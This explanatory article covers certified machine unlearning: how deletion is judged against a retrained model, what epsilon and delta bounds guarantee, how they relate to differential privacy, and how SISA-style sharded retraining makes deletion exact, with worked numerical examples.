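# What certified unlearning promises when it promises a model indistinguishable from retraining

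## What is certified unlearning, and why is it judged against a retrained model?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training records from a model that has already learned from them. Certified unlearning methods include a mathematical proof of the removal. The proof compares the model after deletion with the model that the same training procedure would have produced without the deleted records. Usually nobody has built this second model. The deletion counts as successful if an observer who can see all of a model's parameters could hardly tell which of the two it is.

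### Why deleting a record leaves its effect behind

An operator can delete a record from a database by deleting its row, but a trained model has no such row. It consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit the data. Each record affects many weights, and many other records affect those same weights.

The same is true of an average. Suppose five people report the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, and an analyst publishes the mean, 40. Deleting the fifth person's row does not change the published mean. Anyone who knows the other four values can still work out the deleted one, because the five values must total 200 and the other four add up to 100, which leaves 100 for the fifth.

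Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) coined the term "machine unlearning". It used "lineage" to mean a piece of data and everything a system derives from it. One everyday example came from their own laboratory. A colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!". The colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search from his history, because the inference drawn from the search had not been removed.

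An average is easy to repair, since subtracting the deleted value from the total and dividing by the new count gives 25. Cao and Yang used the same idea to rewrite learning algorithms so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums. They stored these sums and subtracted a record's share when someone asked to delete it. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, the subtraction took under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

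Unlearning is harder in neural networks because each training step starts from the previous step's weights. Removing one record from an early step can change every later one, and there is no stored total to subtract from. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020) also points out, in discussing what an organization should do with its models once users withdraw their data, that deep networks unintentionally memorize some of their training data.

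### How data protection law prompted the research

In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognized a "right to be forgotten". Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* describes the ruling as concerning what appears when someone searches for a person's name. By October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links. Cao and Yang cited the ruling as a reason for companies to want systems that forget. Besides privacy, they cited security, since an attacker may have slipped harmful examples into the training data, and usability, since wrong entries spoil a system's recommendations.

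The EU then wrote a right to erasure into Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016. A person can have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on several grounds, such as withdrawn consent, with exceptions for purposes such as some scientific research. The article does not mention trained models, and there is still dispute over whether it applies to them.

In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduced an email they had received from the UK Biobank, which stores genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. In it, the Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and that their data should no longer be used. Deleting those rows from a local copy was easy, but scientists had already trained thousands of classifiers on the Biobank's data. Nobody had defined what it would mean to delete a participant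 from a classifier whose training involves chance, and Ginart and colleagues set out to do so.

### The retrained model, and why there are many of them

The *training set*, D, is all the data used to train the original model. The *forget set*, S, is the part of D that somebody wants deleted, and the *retain set* is the rest of D. The *retrained model* is a model trained from scratch on the retain set by the same procedure that produced the original. The *training influence* of S is the difference that including S made to the trained model. Unlearning aims to remove this influence.

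Saying "the" retrained model is slightly misleading, because training is random. A neural network usually starts from random weights, and the training program shuffles the records into small batches in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. If an engineer unlearns S, then retrains without S and finds that the two sets of weights differ, the engineer has learned very little, because two retraining runs would also have differed.

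Cao and Yang recognized this difficulty and chose a weak condition, under which unlearning is complete if the result agrees with one of the models that retraining could have produced. But suppose retraining on the retain set produces model X 99 times in 100 and model Y once in 100, and an unlearning method always returns Y. The method satisfies the condition, yet an observer who sees Y has good reason to suspect that a deletion took place.

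Ginart and colleagues closed the gap by comparing whole distributions of models. Suppose we train a model on the retain set a thousand times, with fresh randomness each time. Suppose we also train on all of D and apply the unlearning method to delete S, again a thousand times. The second collection should contain each kind of model about as often as the first does. Nobody has to train these models to prove a theorem about them. The guarantee applies to the procedure, and a single model has it only because it came out of that procedure.

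### What people mean by unlearning

Researchers use the word for methods that promise very different things.

*Exact unlearning* produces a result with the same probability distribution as the retrained model. Retraining from scratch trivially meets this definition. Deleting a stored case from a nearest-neighbour classifier also meets it, because the classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones, so deleting a case removes all its effects.

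*Certified unlearning* allows a small difference between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models, and comes with a proof that the difference stays within a limit set by two numbers, epsilon and delta. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gave such a proof for linear classifiers, which score a case by a weighted sum of its features.

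*Uncertified approximate unlearning* has the same target but no proof of reaching it. Engineers adjust the original weights towards where retraining would probably have put them, then test the result. Guo and colleagues give an example of why being close to the retrained model isn't enough. Suppose a linear model has a separate weight for each training record, and that weight stays at exactly zero if the record was absent. If an approximate deletion shrinks the weight to a tiny non-zero value, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can still see that the record was there.

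*Suppression* makes a model less likely to output something, without showing that the data's influence is gone. Examples include training a model to refuse certain questions and filtering out certain answers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, do not want such methods called "unlearning" at all. They note that paraphrasing a question or training the model a little further often brings back the supposedly forgotten content.

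### Differential privacy in plain words

The idea of limiting how well an observer can tell two distributions apart came from differential privacy, a definition of privacy for database analysis. Differential privacy addresses a problem that Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate with two questions to a medical database: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it? Each answer is a count of many people, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

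The usual remedy is to add random noise. If each count may be off by a few in either direction, the difference between the two answers no longer proves anything about Mr. X, but a count in the thousands is still useful. Noise is a means of achieving differential privacy, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a way of adding noise that obscures individuals' identities. The formal definition is a condition on the analysis: each possible output must be almost as likely with any one person's record in the database as without it. Epsilon measures how much the two likelihoods may differ. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and usually less accurate answers.

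Differential privacy limits only what can happen to a person because their record was included. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, illustrates this with a parable about Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same finding and her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part.

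Certified unlearning takes its measure of closeness from differential privacy but applies it to a different comparison. Differential privacy compares training with a record to training without it, and requires the results to be nearly equal for every record, before anyone requests a deletion. Certified unlearning compares training without a record to training with the record and then deleting it. A model trained under differential privacy therefore already satisfies the unlearning condition for any single record, at the same epsilon, and the operator can answer a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged. Guo and colleagues observe that there is no need to worry about removing data that the algorithm never memorized, but they also say that most differentially private models lose significant accuracy.

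A procedure can support deletion without being private. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a procedure that publishes its entire dataset could support deletion, since one can run it again on the data that remains after a deletion.

### The case for retraining as the standard

Retraining without a record is the standard for deletion because data that never entered the training process cannot have influenced the weights. This standard also avoids the need to find the record's traces in the network. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that there is no clean way to locate a single training example among a model's parameters. The argument holds only if retraining covers every stage that used the data. Cao and Yang's malware detector, for example, used the training examples to choose which program features to look at, so forgetting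 an example meant redoing that choice as well as the training.

Retraining is also available for every learning algorithm. Ginart and colleagues compare it to the one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secret but too cumbersome for most uses. They see the difficulty of deletion as entirely computational, because retraining is always a correct method but takes too much computation. Retraining a large model even once may be impractical, let alone for each deletion request. The retrained model therefore serves mostly as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

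The retrained model also defines how the unlearned model should behave, which tests of a model's outputs do not. In many evaluations of unlearning in language models, researchers ask questions about the deleted material and count failures to answer as success. Yoon and colleagues object that a retrained model might still give partly correct answers to such questions. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score while behaving quite unlike the retrained model it is supposed to match.

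A model can get an answer right without having seen a particular record that contained it, so matching a model retrained without that record doesn't guarantee that the model no longer knows what the record said. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain that unlearning, as formally defined, removes only the additional knowledge the model had *because* it trained on the forget set. They would call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a concept or behaviour wherever in the data it came from.

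In the first of two examples, one training document contains a random 12-digit code that appears nowhere else, and the document's owner has it deleted. A model retrained without the document could produce the code only by guessing among a trillion possibilities, so an unlearned model that matches it must also lose the code. Phone numbers, which Bogen and colleagues use, are a less clean case because a model can learn patterns in them from other people's numbers.

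In the second example, the training set contains thousands of documents that say Paris is the capital of France, and the writer of one, a travel essay, has it deleted. A model retrained on the remaining documents still names Paris when asked for the capital. An unlearning method that left the model unable to do so would fail, because the result would be easy to distinguish from the retrained model.

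## What do epsilon and delta promise about the unlearned model?

A certificate limits how much more often an unlearned model can have some feature than a retrained model has it, and the limit applies in both directions. Guo and colleagues wrote this as two inequalities for a single deleted record. For a forget set S, they become:

P(M(A(D), D, S) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖S) ∈ T) + δ

P(A(D∖S) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, S) ∈ T) + δ

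### Reading the definition symbol by symbol

A is the training procedure, D is the training set and S is the forget set. A(D) is the original model, and A(D∖S) is the model retrained on D without S. The unlearning procedure M takes A(D), D and S and returns the unlearned model.

T is any set of possible models, and ∈ means "belongs to". T could be all models whose third weight is positive, or all models that answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. P is a probability over the randomness in training and unlearning, including any noise the procedure adds, with the data held fixed.

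The probability that the unlearned model is in the set T is at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model is, plus delta (δ). The same bound holds with the two models swapped. The factor e^ε is 1 when epsilon (ε) is 0, about 1.65 when epsilon is 0.5, and about 2.72 when epsilon is 1.

The definition needs the inequality in both directions. Suppose 30% of retraining runs produce a model with some harmless quirk, and the unlearning procedure never does. At an epsilon of 0.5, this procedure satisfies the inequality that caps the unlearned model's probabilities. But an observer who saw the quirk would know for certain that the model came from retraining. The procedure fails the swapped inequality, which caps the retrained model's probabilities, because 0.3 is greater than 1.65 (e^0.5) times zero plus a tiny delta.

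Guo and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every T, every D and every record in D. The most unusual record in a dataset therefore gets the same guarantee as a typical one, rather than a guarantee that holds only on average across people. Because T can be anything, the guarantee also holds against an observer who studies D and S first and then looks for the most revealing feature.

Guo and colleagues describe delta as an upper bound on the probability that the e^ε limit fails. In an extreme case, an operator might retrain properly after each request, except that with probability delta the operator returns the original model untouched. This procedure satisfies both inequalities with epsilon at 0. If delta is 0.00001, the certificate would be valid even though about ten requests in a million would leave the data entirely in place.

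### How well an observer can tell the two models apart

Suppose someone hands an observer a model and asks whether it came from retraining or from unlearning. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, treat this as a statistical test. Whatever rule the observer uses, it sorts all possible models into those it labels "unlearned" and those it labels "retrained". Let T be the models it labels "unlearned". The rule's true-positive rate is the probability that an unlearned model belongs to T, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a retrained model does. Putting this T into the definition gives:

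true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, a rule that wrongly labels 1% of retrained models as unlearned can correctly identify at most 1.65% of unlearned models. If a fair coin decides whether the observer receives a retrained or an unlearned model, no rule can tell which it is more than 62.2% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Ignoring delta, the upper limit is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

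Pandey and colleagues loosen the definition by requiring the certificate to hold only with high probability over the random draw of the data, rather than for every dataset D. Someone whose data ended up in a dataset where the certificate fails would have no guarantee.

### Why the guarantee carries over from weights to answers

Most people never see a model's weights, only its answers. The certificate covers answers too, and the proof takes a few lines.

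The same two inequalities, with the same epsilon and delta, hold for the results of any fixed rule g applied to the model, such as its answer to a question, its score in an exam, or a new model made by training it further. Let B be any set of results, such as all answers that contain the word "Paris". The result g(model) is in B exactly when the model is in the set of models that g turns into members of B. The definition holds for every set T of models, including this one, so the inequalities also apply to the probability that g(model) is in B.

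Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so g may also be random. If we fix the random numbers in advance, g is a fixed rule and the inequalities hold. They still hold when we average both sides over all possible random numbers, because the average of e^ε · p + δ is e^ε times the average of p, plus δ.

An observer can therefore query one released model a million times, and know every record in D and S, without exceeding the 62.2% ceiling. But the proof requires that g takes only the released model as input. It doesn't cover an observer who also kept a copy of the model from before the deletion, and repeated releases need a guarantee that covers the whole series.

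### Working through the numbers

Suppose the retrained model, when asked, states some fact from the retain set with probability 0.9 and fails to state it with probability 0.1. Starting from the failure probability gives the tightest lower bound on the probability that the unlearned model states the fact. At an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the unlearned model fails with probability at most 1.6487 × 0.1 + 0.00001, or about 0.165, so it states the fact with probability at least 0.835. Swapping the two models in the inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.939.

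A certificate therefore requires the unlearned model to keep the information the retrained model would have learned. If an engineer trained the unlearned model to refuse a question that the retrained model would answer, the probability of an answer would drop to zero and the certificate would be false.

The 0.9 is a probability over both training runs and the sampling of words. It could mean that each retrained model states the fact nine times in ten, or that nine retraining runs in ten produce a model that always states it and the other produces one that never does. In the second case, someone who receives a single unlearned model has a probability of up to 0.165 of getting one that never states the fact.

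If every retrained model states the fact at least 90% of the time, the certificate gives a much stronger guarantee than the 0.835 suggests. Let T be the set of models that state the fact less than 90% of the time. No retrained model is in T, so the probability that an unlearned model is in T is at most delta, or one in 100,000.

Delta matters most for rare events. In the earlier example of a document with a random 12-digit code, a retrained model could only guess, so it would produce the code with probability 10^-12. The certificate caps the unlearned model's probability at 1.65 × 10^-12 plus 10^-5. The total is about 10^-5, ten million times the probability of a lucky guess, and epsilon hardly affects it. The operator who occasionally returns the original model nearly reaches this cap if the original always produces the code when asked.

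A certificate meant to protect such a secret therefore needs a far smaller delta, which can require only moderately more noise. In one of the noise-based guarantees that Guo and colleagues prove, delta is 1.5 · e^(−c²/2), where c sets how much noise the method adds. Reducing delta from 10^-5 to 10^-12 means raising c from about 4.9 to about 7.5, so the method needs roughly 50% more noise.

Epsilon has more effect on ordinary behaviour than delta. The table keeps delta at 0.00001 and varies epsilon. The last column shows how low an unlearned model's probability of stating a fact can be when the retrained model's probability is 0.9.

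| Epsilon | e^ε | Best possible score at telling the models apart | Lowest probability of stating the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 0.835 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.728 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 0.261 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.006 |

At an epsilon of 5, certification guarantees very little. An observer could correctly tell the unlearned model from a retrained one 99 times in 100, and the unlearned model could have lost nearly all trace of a fact it was supposed to keep.

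### Why it is not enough for the weights to be close

We can now check the earlier example of a leftover non-zero weight against the definition. Guo and colleagues use a linear regression with d training inputs. Each input is a list of d numbers with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else (a standard basis vector), and the input with its 1 in position i has the target value i.

With three records, the inputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the targets are 1, 2 and 3. The model predicts by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding the results, so each record affects exactly one weight. Training gives weights of about (1, 2, 3). If the training data had never included the third person's record, the third weight would have stayed at its starting value of zero, and the weights would be (1, 2, 0).

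Suppose an approximate deletion method returns (1, 2, 0.001), which is a distance of 0.001 from the retrained model, (1, 2, 0). Let T be the set of all models whose third weight is not zero. The unlearned model is in T with probability 1 and the retrained model with probability 0, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. No epsilon can satisfy this unless delta is 1, and a delta of 1 guarantees nothing. The result would be the same if the leftover weight were a billionth.

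Adding noise makes an unlearned model harder to distinguish from a retrained one, and how much harder depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap between them. Suppose both procedures add a random number to the third weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two bell curves have centres 0.001 apart, a tenth of a standard deviation. If a coin toss decides which procedure is used, an observer who sees the result can guess the procedure correctly at most 52% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.001, the observer could be right 69% of the time.

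The Gaussian version of the definition uses this comparison of two bell curves. In *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, Kuang and Xia (2026) express it with a single number, mu. The unlearned and retrained models must be at least as hard to tell apart as two bell curves whose centres are mu standard deviations apart, judged from a single draw. The choice of measure can change whether a method qualifies. Pandey and colleagues, who introduced the Gaussian version for unlearning, proved that one Newton step (a standard way of correcting the weights) plus noise is enough in models with about as many parameters as records. An earlier analysis of the same setting used epsilon alone and concluded that at least two steps were necessary.

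Yoon and colleagues point out that researchers can also measure closeness in behaviour, for example by comparing two models' answers to a set of prompts. This is a weaker requirement, because a certificate about the weights implies one about behaviour but not the reverse. If the regression model rounded its predictions to one decimal place, the weights (1, 2, 0.001) and (1, 2, 0) would give identical answers to the three inputs, but anyone who could download the weights would still see the leftover 0.001. Which certificate an operator needs depends on whether anyone outside will ever see the weights.

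### Does a certificate about weights tell us anything about behaviour?

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that guarantees should cover a model's outputs rather than its indistinguishability from retraining. For instance, a guarantee could be that a system reveals a user's private information with probability at most 1%. One of their reasons is that a small change in a model's weights can cause a large change in its behavior.

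Their simplest example is a model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. If a is a million, changing b from 1 to 1.001 changes the output for x = 1 by a thousand. They also tested five pretrained image classifiers by flipping the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer, which changed the weights as a whole by no more than 2%. Accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points, and the altered classifiers disagreed with the originals on 24% to 99% of images. Large changes in weights can also be harmless, since many different settings of a big network's weights produce the same outputs.

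This is a good case against using the distance between weights as a standard. Alkhatib and colleagues go further and say that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs. But the definition they print is the distributional one, with both inequalities holding for every measurable set of models, so the argument about g applies to it. Any difference in outputs that an observer could use to tell unlearned models from retrained ones is also a difference in the probability of some set of models, and the certificate already limits those differences.

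In the multiplication example, if retraining always gives b = 1 and unlearning always gives b = 1.001, there is no certificate, for the same reason as in the regression example. Suppose both procedures add noise to b with a standard deviation of 0.01. The outputs for x = 1 then have a standard deviation of 10,000, and the gap of 1,000 between their centres is a tenth of that, the same as for the weights. The noise ruins both models' predictions equally, so an observer can tell the models apart no better from their outputs than from their weights.

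The sign-flipping experiment does not test a certificate either, because it involved no unlearning procedure and no distribution of retrained models. It measured the damage from altering a finished network. If an unlearning procedure regularly returned classifiers that had lost most of their accuracy, and retraining did not, the procedure's certificate would fail on the set T of models with accuracy below 20%.

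Alkhatib and colleagues also show a certified model and a retrained one relying on visibly different parts of a photograph. One pair of models is weak evidence that their distributions differ, because two retrained models could differ in the same way. The certified model came from a method called gradient clipping, developed by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. Their certificate does not use the plain retrained model as its reference, so a difference from that model would not contradict it.

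There is a more limited version of the objection that I think survives. *(None of the certificate's numbers is absolute.)*

The figure of 0.835 follows from the assumption that the retrained model states the fact with probability 0.9, but usually nobody has trained that model to measure the probability. Alkhatib and colleagues note that researchers often end up retraining anyway to check that an unlearned model behaves as it should. If the retrained model would reveal something private, a certified model may reveal it too.

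### Which model serves as the reference?

Guo and colleagues, like Ginart and colleagues before them, compare the unlearned model with the output of plain retraining. A certificate needs randomness on both sides of this comparison, so training must include noise from the start. The noise makes the original model less accurate, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by changing the reference to a model trained without S and then run through the unlearning procedure with an empty deletion request. Since both sides of the comparison now go through the unlearning procedure, it can add all the noise itself, and the original model needs none. But this changes what the numbers mean. In the example of the fact, the 0.9 would have to describe the retrained model after the unlearning procedure had processed it,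 and that model may know less than a plain retrained one.

Koloskova and colleagues use a definition that covers both versions. It requires only that some "certifying algorithm" exist that doesn't use the forget set and whose output is hard to distinguish from the unlearned model. For their own method, they mostly use the same kind of reference as Sekhari and colleagues.

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, accept any reference distribution that does not depend on the deleted record. Their main reason is that people may request deletions in response to a published model, and those requests can leave traces of one person's record in the data that remain. They measure closeness by Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio between two probabilities, whereas epsilon caps the ratio itself. A Rényi bound can be converted to an epsilon and delta, but not the other way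 round. At order 100, for example, a Rényi bound of 0.1 gives an epsilon of about 0.22 with a delta of 0.00001.

### How a useless model can earn a certificate

An unlearning procedure could ignore its inputs and always return a model with every weight at zero. This procedure would fail the definition of Guo and colleagues, because retraining would almost never produce that model. It would pass the definition of Sekhari and colleagues with epsilon and delta both at 0, because it returns the same model whether or not there was anything to delete. It would also pass the definitions of Koloskova and colleagues and of Chourasia and Shah.

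Chourasia and Shah regard this as correct, because a model that never depended on the data cannot reveal a deleted record. They fault the older definitions for excluding a procedure that produces such a model, and they address its uselessness with a separate accuracy requirement.

Sekhari and colleagues also treat accuracy separately. They define "deletion capacity" as the largest number of records that a method can delete while keeping the model's expected error on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even if the deleted records are the ones whose removal hurts accuracy most. A constant model will usually exceed that error limit. For a class of problems with convex error functions, they prove that their method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) records, where n is the number of records and d the number of parameters. Methods that rely on differential privacy alone can delete about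 n/d^(1/2). With a million records and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their method can delete 100,000 records and the methods that rely on differential privacy alone can delete 10,000.

Even exact unlearning can leave a poor model. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating an average from zeros and ones. Suppose 500 people report 1 and 500 report 0, and then 200 of those who reported 1 withdraw. Subtracting their values gives 0.375, exactly the average that retraining would give, but the true population average may still be 0.5.

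*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) shows that the problem goes beyond constant models. Some unlearning methods have a proof that holds for any training procedure. Proposition 5 states that such a method can make hardly any use of the trained model it receives.

The proof uses a deliberately odd training procedure. Choose a marker record that is not in D. The odd procedure trains normally unless the marker is in its data, in which case it returns a blank model with every weight at zero. Now compare two deletions:

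- Train on D, which gives a normal model, and then delete S.
- Train on D plus the marker, which gives the blank model, and then delete both S and the marker.

In both cases the remaining data are D without S. The certificate also covers the odd procedure, so both results must be hard to distinguish from the same reference, and therefore from each other. Applying the limit twice doubles epsilon and multiplies delta by 1 + e^ε. If the method returns a good model when it starts from a normal one, it must also return a good model when it starts from the blank one, and it can only have built that model from the retained data. Gunn calls this retraining in disguise.

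The certificate of Koloskova and colleagues places no conditions on how the original model was trained, so the proposition applies to it. In their experiments, the method outperformed existing alternatives. The proposition doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what can be proved. The proposition is also a weaker constraint when epsilon is large. With an epsilon of 0.5, the two results can differ by a factor of about 2.7, but with an epsilon of 5 the factor is about 22,000, so the result can still depend heavily on the trained model. Under a strict certificate, a method that reliably gives a good model with less work than retraining has to use something specific about how the original model was trained.

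## How does sharded retraining make deletion exact?

Sharded retraining reduces the work of deleting a record by changing how the operator trains the system. The operator divides the data into disjoint parts and trains a separate model on each. A record can then influence only one model, so deleting the record means retraining only that model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training).

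### How SISA trains a system and deletes a record

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 training records. It randomly assigns each record to one of 20 shards, so each shard holds about 50,000, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange weights or training updates. All 20 models answer each question, and the system returns the answer with the most votes.

SISA also saves intermediate versions of each model, called checkpoints. The company divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 1,000 records. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint. It then continues training on the first two slices together and saves another, and so on until the fiftieth step uses all 50,000 records.

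Now someone asks the company to delete a record in slice 30 of shard 7. The company removes the record, loads the checkpoint from step 29 and repeats steps 30 to 50. It must also throw away the old checkpoints from those steps, because the record influenced them. The other 19 models stay as they are.

If every step makes the same number of passes through its data, slicing saves only about a third of the work of retraining a shard's model from scratch, averaged over all slices. The saving is small because the last step takes 50 times as much work as the first, and every deletion has to repeat it. Deleting a record from the last slice repeats only that step, which is about a twenty-fifth of the full work. Slicing also requires a learning method that can continue from a saved state. Neural networks can, but a decision tree has to be rebuilt when new data arrive, because it chooses each split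 using all the data.

### How much work deletions take

A single deletion means retraining on at most 50,000 records, compared with 999,999 for a model trained on everything. The advantage shrinks when the company collects several requests and handles them together. With m shards and k randomly placed deletions, any given shard escapes one deletion with probability 1 − 1/m and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/m)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

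m · (1 − (1 − 1/m)^k)

With 20 shards and 20 random deletions, each shard has a 0.95^20, or about 0.358, chance of containing none of the deleted records, so the deletions affect about 12.8 shards on average. The company then has to retrain on about 641,500 records, only about a third fewer than if it retrained a single model on all the remaining data. With 60 deletions, about 19 of the 20 shards need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the gains from sharding end when there are about three times as many requests as shards.

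If the company instead handles each request as it arrives, 20 deletions require retraining on just under a million records in total, compared with nearly 20 million if it retrained a single model 20 times. Sharding keeps its twentyfold advantage, although the company does more work than if it had waited and handled the requests together.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers with 20 shards of 50 slices each. They deleted about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch and compared the work this required with that of retraining a single model once. The table's second and third columns show the number of deletions and the number of shards the formula predicts they will affect.

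| Dataset | Deletions | Expected shards touched | Speed-up | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 classes) | 4 | 3.7 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The low speed-up on ImageNet comes mostly from the number of deletions, since 39 requests touch nearly every shard. The loss of accuracy has more to do with the task. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, and splitting it 20 ways leaves each model with about 64. (The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.)

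Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the average top-5 accuracy gap on ImageNet from 16.1 points to 11.8. Starting from a pretrained model helped more. Bourtoule and colleagues took a model already trained on ImageNet and sharded only its further training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 10 shards, accuracy was about 4 points below a single model's.

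Another approach puts the data of the people most likely to request deletion in the same few shards. In a simulation with users from three countries, this reduced the number of records used in retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

*SoK* (2026), a review of the field, explains that more shards reduce the computation each deletion needs but leave less data for each model and more models to train and maintain. *IDSISA* (2026), a recent successor to SISA, still lists recovering the accuracy lost to sharding as a problem that earlier exact and certified methods leave open.

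### Why the deletion is exact

The company only needs to know which data went into which model to show that a SISA deletion is exact. In the example, 19 of the models never trained on the deleted record, so their distribution is the same as if the record had never existed. The model for shard 7 restarts from a checkpoint saved before it trained on the record, then trains as it would have without the record. The whole ensemble therefore has the same distribution as one trained from scratch on the retain set, and both inequalities in the definition hold with epsilon and delta equal to 0, without added noise.

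The company can establish all this from its code and training logs, without querying any of the models, because exactness depends on the data and computations that produced the weights.

The argument fails if the record's influence reaches the system by some other route, such as the assignment of records to shards. If the company picks each record's shard independently at random, removing one record doesn't move the others. Some later methods group similar data together to improve accuracy. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, point out that removing one person's data can then change the groups, so the company may have to repeat the entire training.

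Deleted data could also still influence predictions through the rule that combines the models' votes. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an additional model to weight the votes. It would have learned from the training data, so some deletions would have required retraining it too, and they judged the modest gain in accuracy not worth the extra retraining. The argument that deletion is exact also assumes that people don't choose their deletions in response to the published models.

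Retraining repeats the original procedure, so a sharded system has to match a retrained *ensemble*, not a single model trained on all the retained data. In the ImageNet test, the ensemble was noticeably less accurate than such a model, but the deletions were still exact because an ensemble trained without the 39 photographs would have been just as inaccurate.

### A fact that survives an exact deletion

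Suppose a system has five shards, and a user asks it what year a town's bridge opened. Shards 1 to 4 each contain one document that gives the year as 1932, and their models answer correctly. Shard 5 contains no such document, and its model guesses 1950. The system returns 1932 by four votes to one.

The writer of the document in shard 1 then has it deleted. The company retrains that shard's model without the document, so the model can now only guess the date. Even if it also guesses 1950, three of the five models still vote for 1932, and the system's answer doesn't change. The deletion is exact because, if the document had never been in the training data, three models would likewise have learned the date from the other three documents and two would have guessed.

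Suppose the writer of the document in shard 2 also has it deleted. Only two models now vote for 1932. If the other three all predict 1950, the system's answer changes, but if they predict three different years, 1932 wins with two votes. The system's answer depends on how many shards still contain the fact and what the other models predict, but the deletion is exact in both cases.

A document can also influence a model without changing the system's answers. Suppose only one document, in shard 1, contains a certain private address. The model trained on that shard has learned the address, but the other four answer "unknown", so the system never reveals it. Someone who tested only the system's answers would conclude that there was nothing to delete. But the document influenced the first model's weights, and anyone who obtained that model could query it directly. Retraining the shard removes this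 influence, although the system answers "unknown" both before and after.

### Sharding for language models

Applying SISA to a whole language model would mean pretraining many models, each on a fraction of the text. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls SISA-style methods rarely practical for modern language models because they need specialized training pipelines and much more storage. Most of the newer methods therefore start with one pretrained model and divide up only the fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that adapts the model to a task.

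*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only adapters, small sets of extra weights in each layer. Its method, S3T, trains the last layer's adapter on slice 1, the adapter in the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete a record from slice 3, the operator switches off the adapters trained at step 3 or later. The earlier adapters were not trained on the record, so the system can keep running without retraining.

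A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter. S3T therefore trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has three usable slices. In a test with 1,000 deletions on an image dataset, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and retraining fully after each request took 25 times as long. Before any deletions, S3T reduced accuracy only slightly. Llama2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, scored 51.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after fine-tuning with S3T, and 51.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

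Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call S3T exact, but it doesn't quite meet the definition that SISA meets. When S3T drops a slice to delete one record, it also stops using the slice's other records, which retraining on the retain set would have used. The resulting model is free of the deleted record's influence, but its distribution differs from that of the retrained model. It fits the looser kind of definition that Koloskova and colleagues use, which only requires the reference to be independent of the forget set.

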